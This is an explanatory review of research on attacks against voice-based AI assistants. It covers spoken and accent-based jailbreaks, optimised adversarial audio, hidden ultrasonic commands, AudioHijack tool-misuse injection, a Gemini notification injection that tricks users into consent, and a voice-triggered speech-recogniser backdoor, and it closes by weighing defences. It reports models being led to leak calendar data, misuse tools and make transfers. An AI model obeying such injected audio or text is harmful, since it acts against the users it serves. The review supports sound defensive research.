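The left side is the difference in the probability of an unsafe reply between spoken jailbreaks and the same jailbreaks in writing. On the right, δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. A cascade with perfect transcription would have a δ of zero, because its language model would receive the same text either way.

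For persuasive requests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the researchers estimated the divergence (δ) at 0.02. At that value, the formula limits the difference between typed and spoken scores to 0.10, and the measured scores were 0.84 typed and 0.75 spoken. Once δ reaches 2, the formula allows a difference of 1, so it rules nothing out. For ReNeLLM on the same model, the estimate was 3.33, and the score fell from 0.62 typed to 0.36 spoken. For another model, InteractiveOmni, the estimates were above 3 for all three methods, and the score for persuasive requests fell from 0.83 typed to 0.35 spoken.

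The close fit is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the scores measure harmfulness rather than probability and the researchers compared these estimates on only two models. A jailbreak may still work in speech when the divergence is large, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

The formula applies equally to refusals. Plain harmful requests also had similar representations in text and speech, which would explain why models refused them in both. Fixing a weakness in text should therefore help somewhat with speech, at least for clear recordings that resemble those used in training. Most problems arise with recordings unlike those.

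### Language and accent

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested five open models that usually refuse harmful spoken requests. They translated 520 such requests from English into five other European languages and presented them as text and as synthetic speech. Another model, Llama Guard 3, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

On average, 6.2 percent of spoken requests got an unsafe reply, compared with 3.9 percent of typed ones. The difference was largest in German, at 12.3 percent for speech and 3.9 percent for text. In English, speech was slightly safer, at 2.0 percent compared with 2.4 percent for text. These results are compatible with OpenAI's more reassuring figures if OpenAI's converted tests were mainly in English.

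Roh and colleagues tested accents with two kinds of synthetic voice. The first kind came from speech software trained on English as spoken in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. The average rate of unsafe replies to these voices was 2.5 percent, close to the 2.0 percent for American English. The second kind came from software trained on a different language, such as Japanese or Arabic, and then used to read English. The average rate for these voices was 11.4 percent.

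The second figure shows that strange pronunciation can weaken refusals, but it is poor evidence about real people with Japanese accents, because a Japanese speech program reading English text may produce sounds that no Japanese speaker of English would make. The first set of voices is a better guide to such speakers, and in clean recordings it showed only a small effect.

Echo had a much larger effect. Roh and colleagues added reverberation, the overlapping reflections of a voice in a room. With the strongest version, unsafe replies rose from 2.0 to 17.6 percent in English and from 12.3 to 41.6 percent in German. A simulation of an ordinary room also raised the average across languages by about 23 percentage points. OpenAI also reported anecdotally that noise and echo weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour, but gave no figures.

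### Emotion, age and gender

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most carefully controlled of these experiments. The researchers kept the words and the speaker's characteristics fixed and changed only the emotion. Each of 520 harmful requests had a neutral version and versions in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at three intensities, for a total of 8,320 recordings. If fewer than three trained listeners agreed on the emotion and its strength, the researchers made the recording again.

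No single emotion was the most dangerous for all ten models tested, which included two of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 4.8 percent of requests spoken in a disgusted voice and 2.8 percent of those spoken in an angry one. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, anger was the worst, at 8.0 percent compared with 3.3 percent for a neutral voice. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4 percent for every emotion. SALMONN 13B was above 70 percent throughout, so a calm voice was hardly safer than an upset one.

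The researchers conclude that medium intensity often carries the greatest risk, but their evidence is fairly weak. When they compared intensities for each model's worst emotion, medium gave the highest rate of harmful answers in five of the nine models where intensity made any difference. If each intensity were equally likely to rank highest, medium would do so in at least five of the nine about one time in seven. Some of the differences also amount to only a few replies. For Qwen2-Audio, the three intensities produced 12, 18 and 13 harmful answers out of 520.

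In the same experiment, speech was not consistently less safe than text. Averaged over the emotions, six models gave harmful answers more often when requests were spoken, and four did so less often. The size of the change also depends on the measure. When SALMONN 7B received speech instead of text, the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 20 to 87 percent, but the share that a judging model rated harmful rose only from 24 to 28 percent. Many of the additional replies without a refusal phrase neither refused the request nor helped someone seeking harmful information.

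*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects. Tone of voice alone raised the attack success rate by an average of about 9 percentage points across four open models. Attacks in elderly voices succeeded 13 points more often than those in children's voices, and attacks in men's voices succeeded 8 points more often than those in women's. The researchers suggest that the models are better at resisting high-pitched voices, but the study did not vary pitch on its own.

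The two studies' results probably differ partly because they judged success differently. Both took their requests from the same collection, used the same speech software to record them and tested Qwen2-Audio. Yet for requests spoken with no special emotion, Li and colleagues counted 10 percent as successes on that model, and the emotion study counted 1.5 percent. Li and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the model answered directly, while the emotion study counted an answer only if it contained harmful information.

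The full StyleBreak attack first rewords the request to sound emotional, then reads it in an emotional voice of a particular age and gender. A small trained network chooses which of 70 combinations to try on each request. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time and allowed three tries per request. The average success rate across the four models rose from 4.5 percent for plain speech to 12 percent with rewording, 19 percent with the styled voice as well, and 27 percent with the network choosing the style. Each part contributed about a third of the gain, including the rewording, which changes the text rather than the sound.

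StyleBreak helped less against GPT-4o, where it added 2 to 10 points to four existing attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from speakers of many countries and found no variation in its safety behaviour. These results don't conflict, because StyleBreak changed the words as well as the voice and chose among several styles.

### Twenty versions of one request

An attacker doesn't have to know which voice will work, because a best-of-N attack needs only one success. In their 2026 comparison of ten open models, Feng and colleagues tried each of 100 harmful requests 20 times with spoken variations and 20 times with signal changes. The spoken variations changed the synthetic speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The signal changes altered a single English recording, for instance by shifting its pitch or adding noise or echo. Plain speech succeeded for 7.1 percent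 of requests, 20 signal changes for 22.3 percent and 20 spoken variations for 45.8 percent.

The 45.8 percent has to be judged against what 20 tries would achieve without any change in how the request is spoken. If every try on every request independently had the plain-speech chance of success, p = 0.071, about 77 percent of requests would be answered at least once in N = 20 tries, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The observed rate is far lower, which suggests that successes cluster, with some requests answered in many versions and others in none.

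But the average of 7.1 percent hides large differences between models, and these explain most of the gap. A model that refuses every plain request adds nothing to the expected total, however many times an attacker repeats it. The table repeats the calculation for each model:

| Model | Plain request | 20 independent tries, calculated | 20 spoken variations | 20 signal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
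| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 99% | 55% | 62% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 99% | 66% | 40% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 94% | 60% | 37% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 77% | 59% | 34% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 18% | 32% | 3% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 0% | 44% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
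| Average | 7.1% | 51% | 45.8% | 22.3% |

Calculated this way, the expected average is 51 percent, not far above the observed 45.8 percent. The close match is partly a coincidence, because two effects partly offset each other. The five models that answered the most plain requests answered fewer requests over 20 tries than the calculation predicts, so successful attacks on them do seem to cluster on certain requests. The clearest case is Audio Flamingo 3, which should have answered nearly every request within 20 tries but never answered 45 of the 100.

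Four of the other five models answered more requests than the calculation predicts. Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni refused every plain request but answered 44 and 24 of them, respectively, in some other version. The variations must have changed p for these models, though the change could have been small. If each of the 19 altered versions had an average chance of 3 percent of being answered, and the tries were independent, about 44 percent of requests would get an answer at least once.

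The calculation is therefore only an illustration and does not model the attack. Feng and colleagues also set the models to always choose the most probable next token, so repeating an identical recording would normally produce the same reply. All of the gain in the experiment came from varying the recordings. A commercial assistant that chooses its words partly at random could also comply if the same recording were repeated.

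Much of the 45.8 percent may be due to language rather than accent and emotion. The 2,000 recordings drew on ten languages, and only 283 were in English. The rest were translations, so their words would differ even in a written transcript. The signal changes kept the same English words and succeeded half as often. Qwen3-Omni answered one in 100 of the requests altered this way.

This effect is much smaller than the one Roh and colleagues found for a single kind of reverberation. The studies used different judges and mostly different models. Feng and colleagues also replaced recordings that a speech recogniser could no longer transcribe well, which would have excluded the harshest distortions.

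Li and colleagues played six requests to Qwen2-Audio in 20 styles each, and the style that worked best differed from one request to the next. This suggests why searching for a voice works better than always using the same one. A developer who trained the model to resist the most dangerous voice for one request might gain little protection on the others.

### Is safety training too narrow?

The usual explanation is that developers teach a model to refuse mainly with typed examples and, at best, a narrow range of voices. Refusal then becomes less reliable the more a spoken request differs from those examples. Roh and colleagues propose this explanation for their results, which fit it. Of the six languages they tested, only English, which has the most training data, had speech that was clearly no weaker than text, though the two were nearly equal in Portuguese.

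OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that its behaviour would not depend on the speaker, and then found no difference in its behaviour between speakers.

Li and colleagues plotted the internal states of three open models after harmful and harmless requests. Typed harmful and harmless requests formed at least partly separate groups, while spoken ones often overlapped. A model that represents harmful and harmless speech similarly has less to base a refusal on. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can exaggerate or hide an overlap.

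Another possible explanation is that the model mishears the request. It might miss the word that would have triggered a refusal but still recognise enough of the request to answer it. This could account for some of the effect of echo and odd pronunciation. It is less convincing as an explanation for the effect of emotion, because listeners in that study checked that the recordings were natural and matched the written request. It also can't easily explain the effect of the spoken variations in the ten-model comparison, because Feng and colleagues screened those for intelligibility. However, a different model may still mishear a recording that one speech recogniser transcribes correctly.

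The emotion study does not establish the cause. Determining it would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the range of voices used in their safety training, and none of these studies made that comparison. If the cause is narrow training, adding more languages, voices and rooms to the training data would be a fairly straightforward, though expensive, remedy. If the cause is speech recognition errors, better recognition would help more than extra examples of refusals.

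### Sound optimised against a model

The methods described so far require only sending recordings to a model and listening to its replies. An attacker who also has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate a recording instead of searching for one. A program works out which tiny changes to the sound would most increase the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Limiting the size of the changes keeps the result close to the original, so a listener may notice little or nothing.

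Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, optimised a string of text together with noise added to a recording. The text followed a typed harmful request, and the recording was an audiobook passage, a conversation or music. They fitted the text and noise to eight requests and then tested them on 480 others, using four open models.

Text alone succeeded on 91 percent of requests for Qwen2-Audio and 59 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, but only 3 percent for Google's Gemma 3N. Changes to the sound alone were weaker, possibly because the part of the model that encodes speech smooths them out. Combining the two succeeded between 1.5 and 20 times as often as using either alone.

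Gemma 3N resisted the optimised text almost completely and the optimised sound fairly well, but failed much more often when the two were combined. A developer who tested them only separately would have thought the model safer than it was. Krishnan and colleagues also found that optimising the text first and the sound afterwards cut the computing time to between a quarter and a sixth, but lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 points on average.

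The practical threat to a service like ChatGPT is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its voice models, and someone with only a microphone couldn't add the optimised text. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but they can then also remove its safety training directly. Optimised sound is therefore most useful against a product that someone else has built on an open model.

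An attacker may not always need the whole model. Feng and colleagues' survey of earlier work describes an attack by Ziv and colleagues that targets only the encoder, the part that turns sound into internal numbers. Many audio-language models use Whisper's encoder, whose weights are public. The survey also covers attempts to make optimised sounds work on models they were not designed for, and still work when played through a loudspeaker. Feng and colleagues did not test optimised attacks in their own experiments, so they give no rate to compare with the 45.8 percent for spoken variations.

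### Unequal safety for different speakers

Most people who speak with an accent or sound upset are not trying to attack the assistant. If the assistant is less likely to refuse because of how they speak, they are more likely than other users to receive an answer that the developer considers dangerous. The safeguard matters most for someone in distress who asks about self-harm. According to the emotion study, people acting in good faith could also set off unsafe replies by accident.

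In the best available comparison, by Roh and colleagues, models gave unsafe replies to 2.0 percent of requests in clean recordings of American English and 2.5 percent in six other varieties of English. Under the strongest reverberation, the rates rose to 17.6 percent for American English and 35.4 percent for the others, with Kenyan English at 40.9 percent. The models seem to handle an unfamiliar accent or reverberation alone much better than both together. The voices were synthetic and may have differed in more than accent, and the two groups were probably not tested on identical sets of requests. Even so, the gap under reverberation is wide, and a developer who tests accents only in studio conditions could miss it.

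Too many refusals can also put speakers at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its safeguards could cut off more non-English conversations with GPT-4o than necessary. The classifier that checked the assistant's voice was wrong in about 5 percent of the cases it flagged in other languages, slightly more than the 4 percent in English.

None of the studies of accent, emotion or speaking style measured how often assistants refused harmless requests in those same voices. The ten-model comparison counted such refusals, but only for one neutral, middle-aged male voice in English. If a developer made an assistant more cautious with unfamiliar accents, those speakers would get fewer harmful answers and probably fewer useful ones, but a test that counted only successful attacks would record the change as an improvement.

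## Can someone other than the user give the assistant instructions through sound?

Early voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Home usually obeyed any voice in range that spoke the wake word, the phrase that activates the device. In April 2017 Burger King used this in a television advertisement. An actor asked Google Home about the Whopper, and devices in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on it. Within hours, Google stopped the advertisement from triggering its devices.

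Viewers could hear that command, but later the same year, researchers at Zhejiang University in China demonstrated DolphinAttack, which played commands at a pitch too high for people to hear. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, reports that it worked on Siri, Alexa and assistants from Google, Samsung, Huawei and Microsoft. The researchers used it to start a FaceTime call, switch a phone to airplane mode and change the navigation in an Audi. They needed ultrasonic speakers and had to be within about five and a half feet of the device, and sometimes within an inch.

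DolphinAttack exploits an imperfection in microphones. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, model a microphone's output as

output = k₁s + k₂s² + k₃s³ + …

Here s is the incoming sound and the k's are constants. The first term dominates for audible sound, so the microphone reproduces what it receives, but the squared term matters for very high-pitched sound. If an attacker varies the loudness of a high tone in the pattern of a spoken sentence, squaring the tone creates a copy of that pattern at audible frequencies. The microphone's filter then removes the high tone and leaves the sentence, so the assistant receives it as if someone in the room had spoken it.

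Other researchers did not need ultrasonic equipment. NUIT used sound near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary speakers can play. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) warns that a YouTube video could carry it. CommanderSong, from 2018, hid spoken commands in songs. Kingsley reports that the speech recogniser Kaldi picked up as many as 96 percent of them from a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a phone, while none of 204 listeners identified a command. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues describe commands that people hear only as noise. They note that such attacks often depended on detailed knowledge of one recogniser.

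### From fixed commands to open-ended replies

On an older assistant, a hidden command could trigger only the device's built-in commands, such as placing a call or opening a website. The attack succeeded once the speech recogniser produced the attacker's intended words.

An audio-language model has no fixed list of commands. Hidden sound can change its answer about a recording, add a malicious link to the answer or make it reply that it can't hear anything. If the assistant has tools, the sound can also make it search the web or send email. But the reply also depends on the user's request, so a sound that works when the user asks for a summary may do nothing when the user asks for a translation.

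The simplest method is to put an audible instruction in the recording. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with a typed question and a recording that also contained a different, spoken question. GPT-4o's audio model followed the spoken question 97 percent of the time, Qwen2-Audio 90 percent, SALMONN 52 percent, Alibaba's Qwen-Omni-Turbo 8 percent and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal 6 percent.

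These rates partly measure behavior that users want. In a voice conversation, a spoken question normally comes from the user, so a model designed for conversation has good reason to answer it. Hou and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead, although five models are too few to establish a trend. In another test, they added the sound of a toilet flushing to a conversation about the time, and a model then concluded that the speakers were in a bathroom instead of an office. They count this as a successful attack, but a person might well draw the same conclusion.

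An audible instruction has an obvious weakness, which is that the user may notice it.

### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. AudioHijack hides an attack in a recording that sounds nearly normal. For example, the person in the kitchen might ask an assistant to summarise a podcast that the attacker has already altered. The attacker can't see or change the request. An attacker could also join an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing, or post a clip that an automated agent will fetch from the web.

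The attacker needs the model's weights, as users do when they optimise a recording to jailbreak a model. Unlike those users, the attacker controls only part of the input and has to hide the attack from the person using the assistant.

AudioHijack doesn't conceal a spoken command in the podcast. The attacker chooses the reply that the model should give, for example one that announces a web search and then starts it, and alters the sound until the model is likely to produce that reply. Once the model has written the instruction as part of its own answer, it tends to carry it out as though the user had asked. The method therefore works even on models that can't follow spoken instructions. In simplified form, a program looks for the altered recording x̂ that minimises

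average over c of [−log P(r | x̂, c)] + penalty for audible change + penalty for low attention

In this formula, r is the reply the attacker wants and c is something a user might ask. The first term is small only if the model is likely to give r whatever the user asks. Chen and colleagues used 100 different user instructions to create each recording and another 100 to test it.

The last term concerns attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when choosing the next token. When an altered recording failed on a new request, the model had usually given most of its attention to the request. The program therefore favours changes that draw the model's attention to the recording. On Mistral's Voxtral Mini, recordings fitted to a single pair of instructions worked on 18 to 65 percent of new requests, depending on the behaviour and whether the program steered attention. Recordings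 fitted to many instructions worked on more than 77 percent.

### How often did it work?

Chen and colleagues tested 13 fairly small, openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used five kinds of attack that involved no tools, which made models claim to be deaf, refuse harmless requests, state falsehoods, pass on malicious links or adopt a persona such as a pirate. These attacks succeeded 84 to 94 percent of the time on average. The exception was SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42 percent. It converts sound into only 1,000 different tokens, so the attacker has few ways to adjust what the model receives.

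Press reports mention the 13 models and give a success rate of 79 to 96 percent, as in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. Chen and colleagues give the same range in their paper's summary, but both figures come from the tool attacks, which they ran on only three models. The 96 percent is the average for an unauthorised web search, and the 79 percent is for a two-step attack in which the assistant looked up the user's calendar and emailed it to a stranger.

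Voxtral Mini lowered that second average because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. It completed the two steps 59 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal and 95 percent for Ultravox.

Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94 percent of the plain spoken questions in the tests by Hou and colleagues, but AudioHijack got it to misuse tools in 78 to 92 percent of trials. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a developer who tested the model only with audible instructions would have badly underestimated the risk.

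When Chen and colleagues altered only a short passage, the attack's success rate fell from 97 percent in a one-minute recording to 58 percent in a ten-minute one. Doubling the length of the altered passage brought it back up to 89 percent. The lead researcher, Meng Chen, told IEEE Spectrum that preparing the signal takes half an hour. The paper reports 32 minutes for a one-minute recording aimed at the smallest model, but 107 minutes for the ten-minute recording.

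### Can people hear it?

AudioHijack makes its changes to the audio resemble a room's natural echo, which is less noticeable than added noise. Chen and colleagues didn't test the altered audio on human listeners, so their paper doesn't establish the claim in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* that the result is completely undetectable to the human ear.

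They used computed measures of sound quality instead. On PESQ, a speech-quality score that goes up to about 4.5, their altered speech scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for a version that added noise. However, they had already added echo to the original they used for comparison, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the echo. A listener who knew how the podcast normally sounded might notice that the room sounded different, but most people would probably not suspect an attack, and that may be enough for the attacker.

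### Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial services, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. They had prepared the recordings using the openly available versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. The table gives the share of trials in which each service showed the behaviour the recordings were meant to cause.

| Behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
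|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Uses a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model, so the attacks that worked on it did not have access to its full weights. The two models are still from the same family, and the paper describes transfer between model families as insufficient. It includes no results for ChatGPT or Gemini.

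The rates in the table are also higher than an attacker should expect, because Chen and colleagues sent only attacks that had already succeeded on their own copies of the models. Tool attacks had worked about 85 percent of the time on their copy of Phi-4-Multimodal. If the other 15 percent would also have failed on Microsoft's service, the success rate there would drop from 58 percent to about 50.

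Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tested the model through direct, controlled interactions, whereas in practice developers build models into applications, and that it offers developers tools to add further layers of protection. Mistral did not respond. Microsoft's description of the study is accurate, since Chen and colleagues tested standalone models and simple agents with tools they had defined themselves, and they acknowledge that they tested no integrated platforms or devices. But Microsoft leaves it to each developer to add the protection, and it did not say how many do or whether those layers would stop AudioHijack.

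The experiments also delivered the recordings as files rather than playing them aloud. Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who worked on an earlier attack of this kind, told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could weaken the signal. Chen said that his team had since injected sound into a live voice chat, in then-unpublished work. He expects attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose weights are private, to be much harder, although such models may contain openly available parts that an attacker could study.

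### Inaudible speech through ordinary speakers

*Sirens' Whisper*, from March 2026, sends its attack through the air. It uses the same principle as DolphinAttack, but with ordinary loudspeakers and much longer messages. Earlier inaudible attacks could deliver a short command, but the microphone and the room distorted anything longer. Ling and colleagues measured those distortions and shaped the sound in advance to cancel them, so a full spoken prompt reached the assistant in recognisable form.

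The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights, only another model on which to prepare the text. Ling and colleagues report that commercial models failed to refuse in up to 94 percent of cases and gave specific, convincing answers in up to 92.5 percent. They also ran a listening test, which AudioHijack lacks, and participants couldn't tell playback containing the hidden prompt from playback of the background sound alone.

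The main experiments used jailbreaks, which an outsider has little reason to attempt. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can attack their own assistant, and jailbreaking a stranger's would mostly make it say something unpleasant in the stranger's home. The delivery method is more worrying. Ling and colleagues argue that it could carry any spoken instruction, including a command to use a tool. That seems plausible, since the assistant receives ordinary speech, but a high jailbreak rate doesn't show how often such a command would succeed.

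The two attacks also differ in what a transcript would show. In *Sirens' Whisper*, the microphone turns the hidden sound into words, so a cascade is vulnerable too, and a transcript would normally contain the words for a filter or the user to find. AudioHijack works on models that process sound directly. It adds no words to the podcast it alters, so a transcript could look entirely harmless.

### Saying yes to a question nobody heard

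Voxtral Mini tended to ask before it sent an email, which stopped some attacks. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, shows how an attacker could use that kind of confirmation to get the victim's permission. The attack targets the voice assistant of Google's Gemini and starts with a message sent to their phone through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that shows notifications.

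The attacker's instructions arrive as text, in a message that appears among the user's notifications. They take effect when the user asks Gemini to read out recent notifications, as people often do while driving or otherwise unable to look at the phone. In the simplest version of the attack, Gemini reports something false, such as a request from the user's manager to upload documents to a particular folder. The attacker doesn't need to know the manager's name, because the attacker can tell Gemini to attribute the request to a real sender already named in the notifications.

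Getting Gemini to act was harder. In earlier research, SafeBreach had hidden instructions in calendar invitations for Gemini to open a window in the user's smart home once the user said something like "thanks". Google blocked this, and when SafeBreach tried it again through notifications, Gemini refused every time. But Gemini did open the window if it first asked the user whether to open it and the user said yes.

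SafeBreach concluded that Google's safeguard compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if a "yes" made sense as an answer. Google has not confirmed this. If SafeBreach is right, the safeguard depended on the user hearing and understanding everything in that output.

SafeBreach found two ways to make that assumption false. In one, Gemini asked about the window in a language the user didn't speak, then asked in the user's own language whether that was all they needed. In the other, the question about the window appeared only in on-screen text that Gemini didn't read aloud, while Gemini asked aloud whether the user was still there. In both cases the user said yes to the harmless question, and Gemini's record of the conversation showed a yes to the question about the window.

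This flaw is in how consent is confirmed more than in speech recognition. Gemini recognized the user's reply correctly, and the user did say yes. The safeguard failed because it checked the question Gemini had generated and could not detect which question had reached the user. The flaw is much easier to exploit by voice than in a text chat, where someone reading the screen has at least a chance of seeing both questions. Gemini also opens the microphone automatically after a question, which prompts the user to reply.

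With this method, SafeBreach opened windows and got a phone to join a Zoom meeting and stream video from its camera. It also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. Because that memory belongs to the user's Google account, it could affect Gemini on the user's other devices. SafeBreach shows each result in a video but gives no success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear.

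SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach says Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to a content classifier had mitigated the attacks, and it published them on 3 June 2026. A classifier that recognises malicious messages would stop this attack at the start. It wouldn't necessarily make Gemini check which questions the user has heard, so a message that got past the classifier might still get a false yes.

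### A speech recogniser that reacts to one person

In October 2026 researchers described a backdoor attack triggered by the victim's own voice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated by a particular input. According to *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on the Russian site SecurityLab, the researchers retrained speech recognisers to detect one person's voice and alter the transcript whenever that person spoke. The attacker doesn't have to play any sound near the victim, and the victim doesn't have to say a code word.

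The researchers needed only two minutes of real recordings of the target, which they supplemented with speech from a voice-cloning tool. OpenAI's Whisper-medium then performed the hidden behaviour for 90.2 percent of the target's recordings, and Nvidia's Parakeet for 97 percent. Whisper-medium also reacted wrongly to 1.7 percent of recordings of other people. With other target voices, its success rate fell to between about 50 and 68 percent.

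In the most serious test, the altered Whisper-medium transcribed 93.2 percent of the recordings with an added request to transfer $5,000. The researchers then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and Claude models with access to a simulated bank. The transfer went through in 47.9 to 82.3 percent of cases, depending on the model.

This attack is well suited to a cascade, because the transcript passed to the language model contains little sign of an attack. Checking the speaker's identity wouldn't help, because the voice is genuine. A filter on the transcript would probably miss the attack too, because a bank's customer might well ask to transfer money.

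The attacker needs access to the recogniser's training, which rules out most strangers. The most likely victims would be companies that download a modified recogniser from an untrusted source, or whose staff or suppliers tamper with one. The tests covered five voices and one cloning tool. Antipov reports that further training on clean recordings nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium but was noticeably less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni.

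### Has anyone used these attacks outside the laboratory?

None of these studies reports an attack on an unsuspecting user. They differ considerably, however, in how close the tests came to everyday use:

| Attack | What the user hears | What the attacker needs | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Nothing | An ultrasonic speaker close to the device | Phones, other devices and a car |
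| AudioHijack | A recording with some echo | The weights of the model or a close relative | Files sent to 13 models and three commercial services |
| Sirens' Whisper | Background sound only | An ordinary loudspeaker near the device | Commercial and open models, with sound played through the air |
| Gemini notifications | A harmless question | A way to send the victim a message | Google's own assistant, before the mitigation |
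| Voice-triggered backdoor | Their own speech | Access to the recogniser's training | Altered recognisers and a simulated bank |

The Gemini attack was the most practical of these, because it worked on a product people were using and required almost nothing of the attacker. It was also the only one of the five whose vendor reportedly confirmed a mitigation.

Kingsley writes that the documented real-world use of hidden sound is advertising. In March 2016, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers about code that could listen for inaudible signals in television programmes and so record what people watched. A year later, researchers identified 234 Android apps that listened for such signals in the background. These signals tracked people without their knowledge but didn't give instructions to an assistant. Burger King's advertisement gave an instruction to assistants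 in real homes, but everyone could hear it and it did little harm.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim of AudioHijack might find an odd web search in their history and never connect it to a podcast. But an attacker who wants someone's email or money can usually send a fraudulent message, which is easier than preparing a recording for one particular model. Audio attacks may become more attractive as more assistants gain access to accounts and more products use the same few open models, because a single altered recording could then work on many people.

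## What do the defences achieve, and what do they cost ordinary users?

A defence can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. To measure both failures, Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison of ten open models on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first with the guard model VoiceShield and then with a protective system prompt. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer and, in the last row, the share of harmless requests that the systems refused.

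| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak text | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 spoken variations | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 signal changes | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

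### Guard models on the input

VoiceShield classifies a recording in 0.136 seconds. If it blocks the request, the user hears a fixed refusal and the main model never runs. SALMONN-Guard, another guard, is a retrained multimodal model that analyses sound and text together. A third, OMNIGUARD, is a small network that classifies requests by their embeddings, the internal numbers that represent them.

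VoiceShield stopped almost all the spoken jailbreak texts, which then succeeded less often than plain requests. It also cut the success of narrative framing by more than half. But it had little effect on dilution, where harmless material surrounds the request, and almost none on spoken variations.

The number of tries may explain the guard's failure better than language does. Most of the spoken variations weren't in English, but the signal changes were all in English, and most of those that worked without the guard still worked with it. On plain requests, the guard stopped about 38 percent of those that would otherwise have got an unsafe answer. If three of a request's 20 versions would get an unsafe answer, the guard has to stop all three. With an independent 38 percent chance of stopping each, it would succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.38³), close to the measured reduction of about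 4 percent for spoken variations. The three versions are only an illustration, but a guard that misses many single requests will offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

The guard stopped only 38 percent of the plain requests that would have drawn unsafe answers. It also blocked about 16 percent of the harmless requests that the models would have answered, so it is not very selective. It adds little delay, and it shortened the average wait for requests that all ten models refused, because blocked requests skipped the main model.

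Developers can also alter the sound before the model processes it. Feng and colleagues' survey describes defences that add random noise to disrupt the precise changes an attacker has made to a recording. Another defence adds a pattern in selected frequency bands to activate the model's safety features. Adding random noise is risky because attackers also use it.

### A protective system prompt

A protective system prompt tells the model to be careful with harmful requests. It needs no extra model, and in the comparison it reduced the average attack success rate much more than VoiceShield did. The difference was largest for spoken variations. A guard has to recognise the danger in each recording, whereas an instruction to refuse applies however the request is spoken, as long as the model understands the request.

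The protective prompt was less effective than the guard at stopping spoken jailbreak texts. These texts contain commands to ignore the model's instructions, which include the protective prompt. The singing ban in ChatGPT's voice mode had the same weakness.

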